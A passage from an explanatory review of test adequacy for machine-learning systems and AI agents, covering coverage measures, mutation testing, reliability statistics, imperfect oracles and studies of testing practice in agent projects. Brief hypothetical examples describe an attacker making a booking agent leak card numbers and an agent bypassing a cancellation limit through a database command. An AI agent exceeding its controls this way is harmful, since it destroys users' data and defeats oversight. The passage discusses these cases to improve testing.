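With two images and two features, this volume is the area of a parallelogram. If the images' feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the parallelogram is a square and *G* is 1. If they are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the parallelogram is narrow and *G* is 0.01.

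A single pair of duplicate images makes *G* zero, however varied the others are, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. *G* is also zero if the set has more images than features. *G* has an upper limit for a given number of images and features, but reaching it would only mean that the images' features differed as much as mathematically possible. A tester can use *G* to choose the more varied of two test sets of the same size, but not to decide that testing is complete.

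On four datasets and five networks, test sets with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more faults, while the neuron-based criteria showed no correlation with faults. However, the researchers counted faults by sorting mispredicted images into groups, partly by their visual features. A test set with more varied features will have mispredictions in more groups, even if those mispredictions share a cause. The result would be more convincing if the researchers had used repairs to count faults instead.

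Geometric diversity also took much less computing time than the coverage criteria. The tester only has to run VGG16, not the system under test. The slowest part of the calculation compares every image with every other, so it takes about four times as long when the number of images doubles.

The measure doesn't show whether the variety is relevant. A set of images of ships, kitchens and dogs is more varied than a set of street scenes, but it is useless for testing a pedestrian detector. Even a varied set of street scenes may contain no wheelchair users.

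### A grid of situations

Tests are only certain to include wheelchair users if someone lists them as a case to cover. A carmaker can list the factors that might affect its detector, such as weather, light and type of road, and give each a few possible values. Coverage is the share of combinations of these values that have at least one test.

Grids grow quickly, and six factors with four values each already give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as rain with night and rain with motorway, without requiring a test that combines rain, night and motorway. Six factors form 15 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 240 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, so the tester needs at least 16 tests. Six factors need a few more than that, because 16 tests can cover every pair for at most five four-valued factors.

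A smaller grid shows what this saving costs:

| Test | Weather | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | City |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Motorway |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Motorway |
| 4 | Rain | Night | City |

These four tests include every pair of values. If the detector fails only on a motorway on a rainy night, all four will pass. In the larger grid, covering every combination of three values takes at least 64 tests.

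The case for testing pairs of settings comes from ordinary software, where many failures depend on a single setting or on two together. If a program always crashes with a certain pair of settings, one test of that pair will reveal the crash. A learned detector may fail only some of the time under the same pair of conditions. If it misses 20% of people on rainy nights, one photograph of a person on a rainy night has only a 20% chance of revealing the problem. The tester needs 14 independent photographs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

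The choice of factors matters more than how coverage is calculated. If nobody lists wheelchairs, the carmaker can fill all 4,096 squares without testing the detector on one. The values matter too, because "rain" might mean drizzle in every test photograph. Developers know which conditions are technically difficult, but they also have an interest in leaving out those that their system handles badly, so they shouldn't draw up the list alone. Accident investigators know which situations injure people, and wheelchair users know about situations that a developer may never have met. When the detector fails because of a condition that the grid doesn't include, someone should add that condition as a factor, even though this lowers the coverage score.

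### Coverage for agents

A tester of a hotel's booking agent could draw up a similar grid of requests, but the agent also has tools whose use the tester can count. Bhardwaj proposes five measures:

| Coverage of | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools the agent has used, as a share of those available |
| Paths | Different sequences of decisions seen, as a share of the estimated total |
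| States | Different situations the agent has been in, on a scale that approaches 100% |
| Boundaries | Extreme values tried for the tools' settings, as a share of all such values |
| Models | Language models tested, as a share of those the agent should work with |

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If testers have seen *d* different paths, *f*₁ of them once and *f*₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

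*d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If the tests have taken 30 paths, 12 of them once and 6 twice, the estimated total is 42 paths and path coverage is 71%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to about 45 and coverage falls to 69%, although the tests have become more thorough. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall in this way and shows that the effect fades as testing continues.

State coverage is 1 − e^(−*s*/λ), where *s* is the number of different states seen and λ is the number the tester expects. A tester who sees as many states as expected scores 63%. The overall score is the geometric mean of all five measures, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

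These scores depend on the agent's behaviour as well as on the tests. A confused agent that tries every tool before cancelling a booking produces higher tool and path coverage than a competent agent that goes straight to the right tool, so the same tests look more thorough with the confused agent.

Bhardwaj also proposes mutation testing for agents. A tester might delete an instruction from the prompt, remove a tool, give a tool a misleading description, substitute an older model or cut the input short. The tests kill the resulting mutant if their verdict changes, the pass rate changes significantly, or the agent's behaviour shifts in some other measurable way. But some of the proposed changes are not faults. Replacing "summarise" with "condense" should make no difference to a good agent, so a test set that fails to kill that mutant has not missed a fault.

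Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent to the original, and excludes it, if enough trials reveal no significant difference. If those trials use the same scenarios as the tests, the tester will exclude the mutants that the tests fail to detect, and a weak test set could score close to 100%. Bhardwaj mentions the risk of inflated scores and leaves better methods to future work.

Most of this remains a proposal. The paper argues that higher coverage goes with finding more faults, and cites its experiments as support. Those 5,250 runs produced figures for the agents' text length, cost and speed, but none for how coverage or mutation scores relate to faults found. Bhardwaj describes experiments with deliberately worsened agents as still in preparation. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* finds no widely accepted standard of adequacy for agents and says any such measure must allow for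 variation between runs. For example, an agent that uses the refund tool correctly once may misuse it the next time.

### Covering the requirements in a prompt

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the requirements in a programming request have at least one test. This newer measure has been tested against real failures, but it assesses tests of the code that a language model writes, not tests of the model itself.

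Their example is a request for a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result and converts it to binary, but returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. A program written by a language model might leave out the last requirement. Two ordinary tests would then run every line of the program and pass. A third test, with *n* = 7 and *m* = 5, would reveal the mistake but would not increase code coverage, because the program has no code for that case.

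To match tests with requirements automatically, Tambon and colleagues use a second language model:

1. Software splits the request into separate requirements.
2. The model considers whether a test follows from the request, and the software records how surprised the model is by the answer "yes". Surprise is high when the model gives that answer a low probability.
3. The software increases the weight that the model's calculations give to one requirement, and measures the surprise again.
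4. If the surprise has fallen by more than a set amount, the test covers that requirement.

Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that, according to the model, have at least one related test. A full score does not mean that one test per requirement is enough.

Tambon and colleagues tried the measure on two collections of programming problems. Among test sets of the same size, those with higher prompt coverage were more likely to detect a faulty program. For sets of three tests, the estimated chance of detection was higher at full coverage than at no coverage, by 39 or 15 percentage points on the easier collection and by 7 or 9 points on the harder one, depending on which model measured the coverage.

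They then had GPT-4.1-nano write extra tests for programs whose faults the existing tests had missed. Given the request with the uncovered requirements marked, the model wrote tests that detected 43 of 88 faults in the easier collection and 39 of 68 in the harder one. Given the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked, it wrote tests that detected only 16 in each.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage measure, because what the model reads also affects its tests. A model can work out the right answers from the request, but it may copy mistakes into its tests if it reads a faulty program instead. A third group of tests, written from the request without marks, would show how much the marks contributed.

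### Would the oracle notice?

A test set can score high on any of these measures even if the oracle misses failures. A photograph of a wheelchair user in the rain fills its square in the grid even if the annotator overlooked the wheelchair user. A varied set of photographs reveals no failures until somebody judges the model's answers. The hotel's agent raises tool coverage just as much whether it refunds the right amount or the wrong one.

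Mutation testing comes closer to testing the oracle, because each mutant's accuracy depends on the labels. But the tester kills a mutant by comparing it with the original, and a developer who has made a real mistake has no correct original. The mutated lesion classifiers in the example had an average accuracy of 92.8%. If the requirement were 92%, a developer who had trained on the same wrong labels would accept the model.

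In the experiment with generated programs, tests often exposed a fault without detecting it. In the easier collection, the tests written from the faulty code made 54 of the 88 programs behave differently from a correct program, but detected the fault in only 16. In the other 38, the test input exposed the fault, but the expected result was wrong or too loosely specified to reveal it. Even the tests written from the request detected only 43 of the 81 faults they exposed.

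Testers can include the oracle in a mutation score by using Staats and colleagues' definition, which counts a mutant as killed only if the oracle rejects it. If the lesion classifier's oracle is the 92% requirement, a mutant with 92.8% accuracy survives, and extra copies will not kill it. To kill it, the developers would have to set a stricter requirement or add photographs on which the wrong labels reduce accuracy more.

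## How many tests support a claim about failures in use?

A hotel can test its booking agent on every tool, situation and requirement and still not know how often the agent will make a mistake next month. A tester can estimate this as a pollster would, by running the agent on a random sample of guests' requests. On this view, the hotel has tested enough when the results support a stated failure rate at a stated level of confidence.

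### The operational profile

The sample has to come from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of inputs that the system meets in use. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of input *x*, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the system fails on it, the failure rate in use is

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *F*(*x*)

Suppose the hotel's agent fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 4% of group bookings. If 5% of requests are group bookings, the failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%. At a conference hotel where half the requests are group bookings, the same agent fails about 2% of the time. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a claim about reliability must specify the users as well as the system.

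Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions were of the first kind and the rest were of the second, the user would see an accuracy of about 87%. With the opposite mix, it would be about 59%. The evaluation comes from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure.

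### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Choosing difficult inputs helps testers find failures to repair, but the results can overstate how often the system fails in use. If 80% of the hotel's tests are group bookings, the agent fails 3.2% of the tests, more than ten times its failure rate in use. The same tests can later understate that rate. Once developers have fixed every failure the tests revealed, the agent passes them all, although its failure rate in use may have hardly changed.

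Zhao illustrates this with a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

Tests designed to find failures can still contribute to an estimate of the failure rate in use if the tester weights them to match the mix of requests in use. If group bookings make up 80% of the tests but 5% of use, each one gets a weight of 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06, while each ordinary request gets 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The tester has to know both mixes, and weighting can't make up for a kind of request that the tests leave out.

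### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each input drawn independently from the operational profile. It passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants this probability to be no more than α, so that a system with a failure rate of *p* or higher rarely passes. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives the zero-failure bound:

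*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05:

| Claim about the failure rate | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

A handy approximation is three divided by the failure rate.

If the tester allows one failure, the claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 tests. The tester has to decide in advance whether to allow it. If the tester plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 4,740, the chance of passing a system that fails once in 1,000 runs rises from 5% to 7.6%.

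The zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which proposes statistical rules for ending a test, considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate. If the permitted rate is 1 in 1,000, such a system has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. To raise that chance to 90% while keeping the same protection against bad systems, the tester needs about 25,500 tests and can allow up to 17 failures.

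### What the oracle misses

These figures assume that the oracle notices every failure. If it detects only a share *s* of them, the tester sees failures at a rate of *sp*, and the bound becomes

*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *sp*)

If the oracle misses 20% of failures, the number of tests required rises from 2,995 to 3,744. If it misses half, the number rises to 5,990. Similarly, 2,995 passes support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 if the oracle is perfect, but only below 1 in 800 if it misses 20% of failures. Judging whether a set of tests is large enough therefore requires knowing how good the oracle is. Staats and colleagues reached the same conclusion for artificial faults in small programs.

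Testers can estimate *s* by having people check a sample of verdicts, as they do to calibrate a language-model judge. This is hard for a system that fails once in 1,000 runs, because a random sample of 2,000 runs contains only about two failures.

Uncertainty about the oracle also limits how confident a tester can be. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight found in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that a tester can sometimes establish a very low failure rate even if the oracle misses some failures, but may not be able to have very high confidence in it. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the oracle can't detect the relevant kind of failure at all, a bad system has at least a 10% chance of passing every test. The tester's confidence then can't exceed 90%, however many tests they run, though a different oracle might raise that limit.

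False alarms also matter. An oracle that wrongly rejects 1 correct output in 1,000 would fail a perfect system in 95% of 2,995-test trials. False alarms are easier to deal with than missed failures, because a person can recheck three rejections but not 2,992 acceptances. In Guerriero's experiment with handwritten digits, a majority vote made a network look too reliable, but an oracle made of rules, most of them learned from data, underestimated its reliability at about 92% instead of 96%. Guerriero prefers the underestimate, which is the safer mistake, although it could lead a team to reject a good system.

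### Fewer labels for the same precision

Where correct answers are expensive, testers can save labels by choosing inputs more carefully. In stratified sampling, they divide the inputs into groups, test a random sample from each and weight the results by each group's share of use. If *Wⱼ* is that share, *pⱼ* the group's failure rate and *nⱼ* its number of tests, the variance of the estimate is

Σ *Wⱼ*² *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*) / *nⱼ*

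For the hotel where 5% of bookings are group bookings, giving group bookings a quarter of the tests reduces the variance to 54% of what simple random sampling gives, so 54 tests achieve the same precision as 100 randomly sampled ones. The best division of tests depends on the failure rates, which the tester has to guess.

Stratifying on a bad guess can be worse than not stratifying. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, grouped images by how confident a network was in its answers. They gave the most confident 80% of images only 20% of the tests, assuming the network made few errors there. With well-trained digit readers, the method needed only 20% to 38% as many labels as random sampling. The researchers then swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, which made the networks confidently wrong, and the method needed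 about three to four times as many labels as random sampling. The formula predicts a similar increase. If errors are equally common in all three groups, the variance is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random sampling.

Their own method, conditioning, uses the network's last hidden layer, the one just before its output. The tester divides each neuron's range of outputs into 20 sections and records how often the unlabelled images from use fall into each section. Software then looks for a small sample with similar frequencies:

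1. It picks 30 images at random.
2. It draws 300 random groups of five more images and adds the group that brings the sample's frequencies closest to those in use.
3. It repeats the second step until the sample reaches the number of images that the team can afford to label.

The estimate is the model's accuracy on this sample. This method gives each section about as much weight as it has in use, whereas neuron coverage increases with every section the test set reaches, however rare.

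In these experiments, conditioning needed about half as many labels as random sampling, and it still worked when the training labels had been swapped. The saving fell to about 30% for a network with 98.7% accuracy, so the method helps less when failures are rare. The samples were also far too small to support a claim about 1 failure in 1,000. With 180 labelled ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of the estimate was a little over two percentage points. Because the software doesn't select the sample at random, the zero-failure bound doesn't apply.

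### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Developers can often fix or plan for a failure they know about, so they may care more about new kinds. They can estimate the chance that the next run reveals a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Turing. If 12 kinds of failure have each occurred once in 1,000 runs, the chance is about 1.2%.

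In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a stopping rule that stays valid even if developers check the results after every run. In a simplified version, an imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. The gambler starts with $1, which grows by 10% after each run without a new kind of failure and shrinks to a tenth after a run with one. If the chance really is 10%, the money stays the same on average (0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), and the probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The developers can stop once it reaches $20, for instance after 32 runs in a row without a new kind of failure. The full method combines many bets of different sizes and starting times, so that the many discoveries early in testing don't wipe out the gambler's money.

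The researchers also allow for a known difference between the mix of tasks in testing and in use, and for a fallible automatic judge. They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, again with a limit of 10%:

| How the tester labels sessions | Reliable labels needed | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable label for every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| A cheap judge, corrected with audits | 896 | 8,943 |
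| A cheap judge, used only where its uncertainty is low | 3,297 | 6,291 |

Auditing saved 2,149 labels but took 5,898 extra sessions, so it saves money only if a label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a session. The third method was worse than labelling everything. The "reliable" labels in this experiment came from a language model, so the savings are better established than the failure rates. The 10% limit is also loose, since at most about a fifth of the sessions contained a failure.

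### When the assumptions fail

Tests often resemble each other more than the formulas assume. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested three models on reading the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs. If the runs were independent tests, its failure rate would be below 3.3% with 95% confidence, but if repeating a chemical adds no information, there were only nine tests and the bound is 28%. The researchers chose the chemicals by hand, so strictly neither bound applies to chemicals in general. Across all three models, they put the effective number of tests between 9 and 267. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, develop a cautious method for drawing conclusions from tests that may be related.

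The operational profile can also change. If group bookings rise from 5% to 20% of the hotel's requests, the failure rate roughly triples, from 0.3% to 0.9%. A tester can guard against this by testing each kind of request separately. If the agent passes 2,995 ordinary requests and 2,995 group bookings, the claim of 1 in 1,000 holds for any mix of the two. It doesn't hold for a new kind of request, or if the group bookings become more complicated. Even wording can matter. Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of Llama 2, an early open model, changed by up to 76 percentage points when researchers changed only the format of the prompt.

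Tunctürk and colleagues handle an uncertain profile by calculating a range of failure rates. For a system in which three models voted, the estimated rate ran from 3.6% to 6.2%, assuming that exactly 20% of chemicals had a single hazard statement. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% increased the width of the range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty came from having too little evidence about the models.

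Earlier test results may no longer apply after an update. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. A strict tester would therefore discard all earlier results, so a hotel whose provider changes the model every month would need 2,995 new tests each time. Keeping the earlier results requires a reason to believe that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

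The statistics don't work against an attacker. A request that makes the agent reveal guests' card numbers might occur by chance once in a billion requests, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every minute. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs adversarial testing.

### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

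Testing can be much faster than use when inputs are rare. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up this way. For agents, the obstacle is money. At $5 a run, the low end of Bhardwaj's estimate for complex tasks, the 3 million runs needed to support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in a million would cost $15 million.

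Combining several less reliable programs doesn't avoid this testing, because programs written by separate teams don't fail independently. If they did, and three programs each failed once in a million executions, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than if the versions had failed independently. To show that shared failures are rare enough, a tester would need as much testing as for a single ultra-reliable program.

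Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what the assessor believed beforehand. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a program survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without one. Likewise, an assessor must observe a billion failure-free hours before there are even odds of a billion more.

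### Evidence from outside the tests

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but doubts about the oracle and the simulation then limit what those tests can show. They held that how much a tester can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, beyond which no claim is possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

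A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded on all of *n* previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, that probability is 90%.

Evidence that a program has no relevant fault at all is more powerful. Suppose a proof or a careful review makes an assessor 90% sure of this before testing, and the program then passes *n* tests. In the worst case, a faulty program would have about an even chance of surviving *n* uses. The probability of a failure in the next *n* uses is then

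(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 2.6%

compared with 50% for the assessor who started with no knowledge. This argument can't apply to a lesion classifier that everyone knows is wrong 7% of the time, but it can apply to a simple program that restricts what a learned system does.

The hotel could add a short program that blocks any command to delete more than one booking. Suppose the agent attempts such a deletion in at most 1 run in 1,000, and the program has a 1% chance of containing a fault. Whether it contains one doesn't depend on when the agent goes wrong, so the probability of losing the bookings in any run is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Testing that claim directly would take about 300,000 runs, but testing the claim about the agent takes only 2,995. The 1% is still a judgement, although a few lines of code are much easier to examine than a language model. If the program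 does contain a fault, the real risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

Use also provides evidence. A hotel chain that handles 10,000 requests a day collects 3 million in ten months, more than any test team could afford to run. But the oracle is often weaker in use than in testing, because guests may report overcharges but not undercharges. The first guests also bear a risk that testing hasn't ruled out. The chain can reduce this risk by starting with a few hotels, having staff approve every refund, and relaxing these limits only as it gathers more evidence.

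## What do surveys, standards and working projects treat as enough?

A hotel needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to claim that its booking agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. It can't use statistics to decide whether that is the right claim to make or what else to test. For those decisions, it could look at what researchers recommend, what standards and laws require, and what other developers do.

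### What researchers have studied

Most research on testing learned systems is recent and concerns supervised learning. Zhang and colleagues found that 85% of the papers in their survey had appeared since 2016. About 120 of the 144 papers dealt with supervised learning, three with unsupervised learning (where the training data have no labels) and one with reinforcement learning. Most of the
papers, 93 in all, dealt mainly with correctness and robustness, and only a few examined privacy, efficiency or whether people can understand a model's decisions. Research has therefore concentrated on the systems for which an oracle is easiest to get, since the labels that supervised learning needs can also serve as an oracle.

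Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020), in *Testing machine learning based systems*, reviewed the narrower subject of functional testing, which checks whether a system does what it is meant to do. They answered 33 research questions about 70 studies. Their database search found only 47 of these, and they found the other 23 by following citations, because much of the work appears outside software-engineering journals and conferences.

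Paper counts for the same review can differ between surveys. Zhang and colleagues count 39 papers in Braiek and Khomh's review, but Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, counts 37. Giray also gives 138 papers for Zhang and colleagues' survey instead of 144. These differences are too small to affect the conclusions, but they are a reason not to read much into exact counts.

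Of the 70 studies that Riccio and colleagues examined, 50 used an oracle. Of these, 22 used a metamorphic relation, ten used a failure specific to the field, such as a collision, six compared several implementations, and six checked the model's answers against labels that people had assigned. Few of the studies relied on labels alone, although Seca regards the data as the oracle in machine learning. Labels still matter in much of the metamorphic work, because the tester often starts from an input with a known label and assumes a slightly altered copy should get the same answer.

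Researchers agreed less about adequacy. Only 24 of the 70 studies used an adequacy criterion, and together they used or proposed 28 different ones, so a developer in 2020 would have had trouble identifying a standard criterion.

Riccio and colleagues also found that 64% of the studies tested a model by itself and 27% tested a whole system. Only two studies examined how several models in the same system work together. The literature therefore covered model errors, such as a detector missing a pedestrian, much more than the system failures that can follow, such as the car hitting the pedestrian.

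Only eight of the 70 studies tried their method on an industrial partner's system, and 50 shared no code or data that others could use to repeat the work. Giray reviewed 141 studies on all aspects of engineering machine-learning systems and found that testing was by far the most popular topic, but engineers still had only prototypes and proposals with weak experimental support.

The same problems recur in the shorter reviews. Marijan and Gotlieb list missing oracles, the impossibility of testing every input and the quality of test data among their six main challenges. They object that existing methods often assume the data is good. They add that metamorphic relations, the most popular answer to the oracle problem, take a lot of work to write when the range of inputs is large.

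Seca describes dataset coverage, an adequacy measure that Nakajima and Bui proposed. The tester uses metamorphic relations to generate new data, then measures how well the tests cover the characteristics of the population in the training data. Complete coverage is impossible because another data point can always fit between two neighbouring ones. The tester also has to choose the measure's settings. Like geometric diversity, dataset coverage may help the tester compare two test sets, but it doesn't define when to stop testing.

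### The same words for different things

Some apparent disagreements between the surveys are differences in vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues use "bug" both for any gap between what a system does and what it is required to do, and for the defect behind that gap. Riccio and colleagues expect every model to make some mispredictions and count a failure only when the rest of the system doesn't prevent the consequences. They call the system's inability to cope with them a "data sensitive fault", one that causes a failure only for particular inputs.

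Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1,000 people in a simulation, but the car still brakes for 990 of them because its radar detects them. Riccio and colleagues would count ten failures. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, someone who requires the detector to find everybody could count 1,000. Two studies that report how many "bugs" a method found may therefore not be comparable, even if they used the same car.

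"Non-determinism" also has more than one meaning. For Riccio and colleagues, it mainly means that training twice on the same data can produce models that behave differently. For Marijan and Gotlieb, it also means that one trained component can give different outputs for the same input.

The most important difference is in what people mean when they say a model "has been tested". Marijan and Gotlieb observe that machine-learning researchers use "testing" to mean measuring a model's accuracy on held-out data during development. Software testers use the word more broadly, to include checking how the model works with other components and whether the whole system is reliable and fast enough.

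In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish evaluation from testing for agents. They use "evaluation" to mean measuring how well an agent performs, including its accuracy and safety, often on a benchmark. They use "testing" to mean checking that the software works as its developers intended and that later changes haven't broken it. An agent can do well in an evaluation even if nobody has tested what it does when a tool stops responding.

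### What changed with agents

The surveys from around 2020 mostly describe programs that turn one input into one prediction. Newer work deals with systems that search files, run commands and call other services. The oracles have changed too. Language models were not among the main types of oracle that Riccio and colleagues counted, but in 2026 Mughal and Bilal could review 83 studies of language-model oracles.

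Researchers have begun to study what developers do as well as what other researchers propose. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* found no widely accepted adequacy standard for agents and lists what teams use instead. Teams try unusual cases, ask experts in the field which situations matter, group similar user requests, review a sample of trajectories and set their own limits on failures. These are reasonable ways to find problems, but two teams that follow them can do very different amounts of testing, and neither can show that it has done enough.

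The article gives organisations a checklist for before, during and after an agent's introduction. Before introducing an agent, for example, a team should define what it must achieve, run complete tasks in a realistic environment and decide which actions need human approval. Once the agent is in regular use, the team should also report how varied its trajectories have been and which kinds of failure the tests have covered. The checklist doesn't set a minimum for any of these, which is understandable because a minimum that suits a film recommender would be far too low for an agent that approves loans. The team therefore still has to decide what is enough.

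According to the article, commercial tools can store an agent's intermediate decisions and tool calls, but developers rarely turn what they see there into automatic checks. For example, a developer might notice that an agent looked up the wrong customer before correcting itself, and fix the prompt without writing a test to catch the same mistake later.

The article reports that only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects address non-functional requirements, which concern how a system works rather than which task it performs. These requirements include security, privacy, speed and recovery when a tool fails, and most of the tests are about security. The figure comes from *Tangent*, a 2026 study by Pan, Stennett and colleagues, which is also the article's source for how teams judge adequacy. Rangeet Pan is an author of both, so the article does not independently confirm the study.

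A low share of security tests doesn't prove that a project neglects security, because one good test of an agent's permissions can be worth more than fifty tests of how it formats dates. Speed and security tests also make up a low share for practical reasons, because a realistic speed test needs realistic load and a security test needs someone to invent an attack.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), a separate group, reached a similar conclusion in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* after reading the code, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects. They found that most tests checked that basic functions worked, and that tests rarely covered hostile input, extreme values or failures that develop over several tool calls.

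In 152 of the projects, an agent had several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. For example, a hotel's agent might be able to cancel bookings through a booking tool or with a database command. If the tool allows only one cancellation at a time, a test of the tool will pass, but the agent can still delete every booking with a command. Of these projects, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation and 106 isolated the agent from other systems in some way. Dai and colleagues recorded whether these safeguards existed, not whether they worked on every route, so the projects are probably less safe than these figures suggest.

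*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) responds to the lack of common practice by proposing a shared language for messages between agents, with features for testers that are meant to make agents easier to test. This could make it easier to reuse tests across projects, but it wouldn't determine how many tests a project needs.

### Where developers put their effort

Hasan and colleagues examined the unit tests of 439 agent applications and 39 agent frameworks, which supply reusable parts for building agents. More than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, whose behaviour is mostly predictable. Less than 5% went into the part where the language model plans what to do. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests.

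The researchers illustrate the risk with an imaginary home assistant. When someone says it is too dark to read, the assistant turns on the lights. A few weeks later, the provider updates the language model without notice, and the assistant sometimes asks whether the person would like a lamp on instead. Every unit test of the light switch still passes. To notice the change, the developer would need a test that sends the same request to the new model and checks what the assistant does.

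Many developers handle varying output with looser checks, such as whether an answer contains an expected item, because a test that requires exact wording would keep failing on acceptable answers. Few use tools made for the purpose. For example, DeepEval, which scores the output of language models, appears in about 1% of tests.

These percentages measure where developers put their effort, not whether it was enough. In a project with 40 tools and one prompt, most tests will naturally cover the tools. The study also covers only unit tests, and a team may check its prompts in a separate evaluation. Still, 1% is so low that many projects probably have no automatic way to detect when a change to the prompt or model makes the agent worse.

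### Ten agent projects measured

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thorough the tests were for the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents. A harness is the ordinary software around the language model. Unlike a neural network, it consists of instructions that a person or a model wrote, so code coverage has its usual meaning.

They looked especially closely at code that depends on the language model. A line belongs to this group if the model's output can affect the values it uses or whether it runs. For example, if the model's reply requests a web search, the code that reads the reply and starts the search belongs to the group, but the code that loads the user's settings at startup does not. Software traced these connections through each project. On average, 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches depended on the model.

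The table gives the results as percentages. The mutation score covers only the code that depends on the model.

| Project | Lines, whole project | Lines, model-dependent | Branches, whole project | Branches, model-dependent | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 67 | 55 | 50 | 53 | 42 |
| Aider | 59 | 54 | 49 | 49 | 35 |
| SWE-agent | 59 | 45 | 41 | 44 | 24 |
| PR-Agent | 38 | 27 | 28 | 26 | 17 |
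| GPT Researcher | 26 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Browser Use | 38 | 28 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| RD-Agent | 21 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenClaw | 60 | 57 | 51 | 51 | 53 |
| Roo Code | 57 | 68 | 49 | 62 | 61 |
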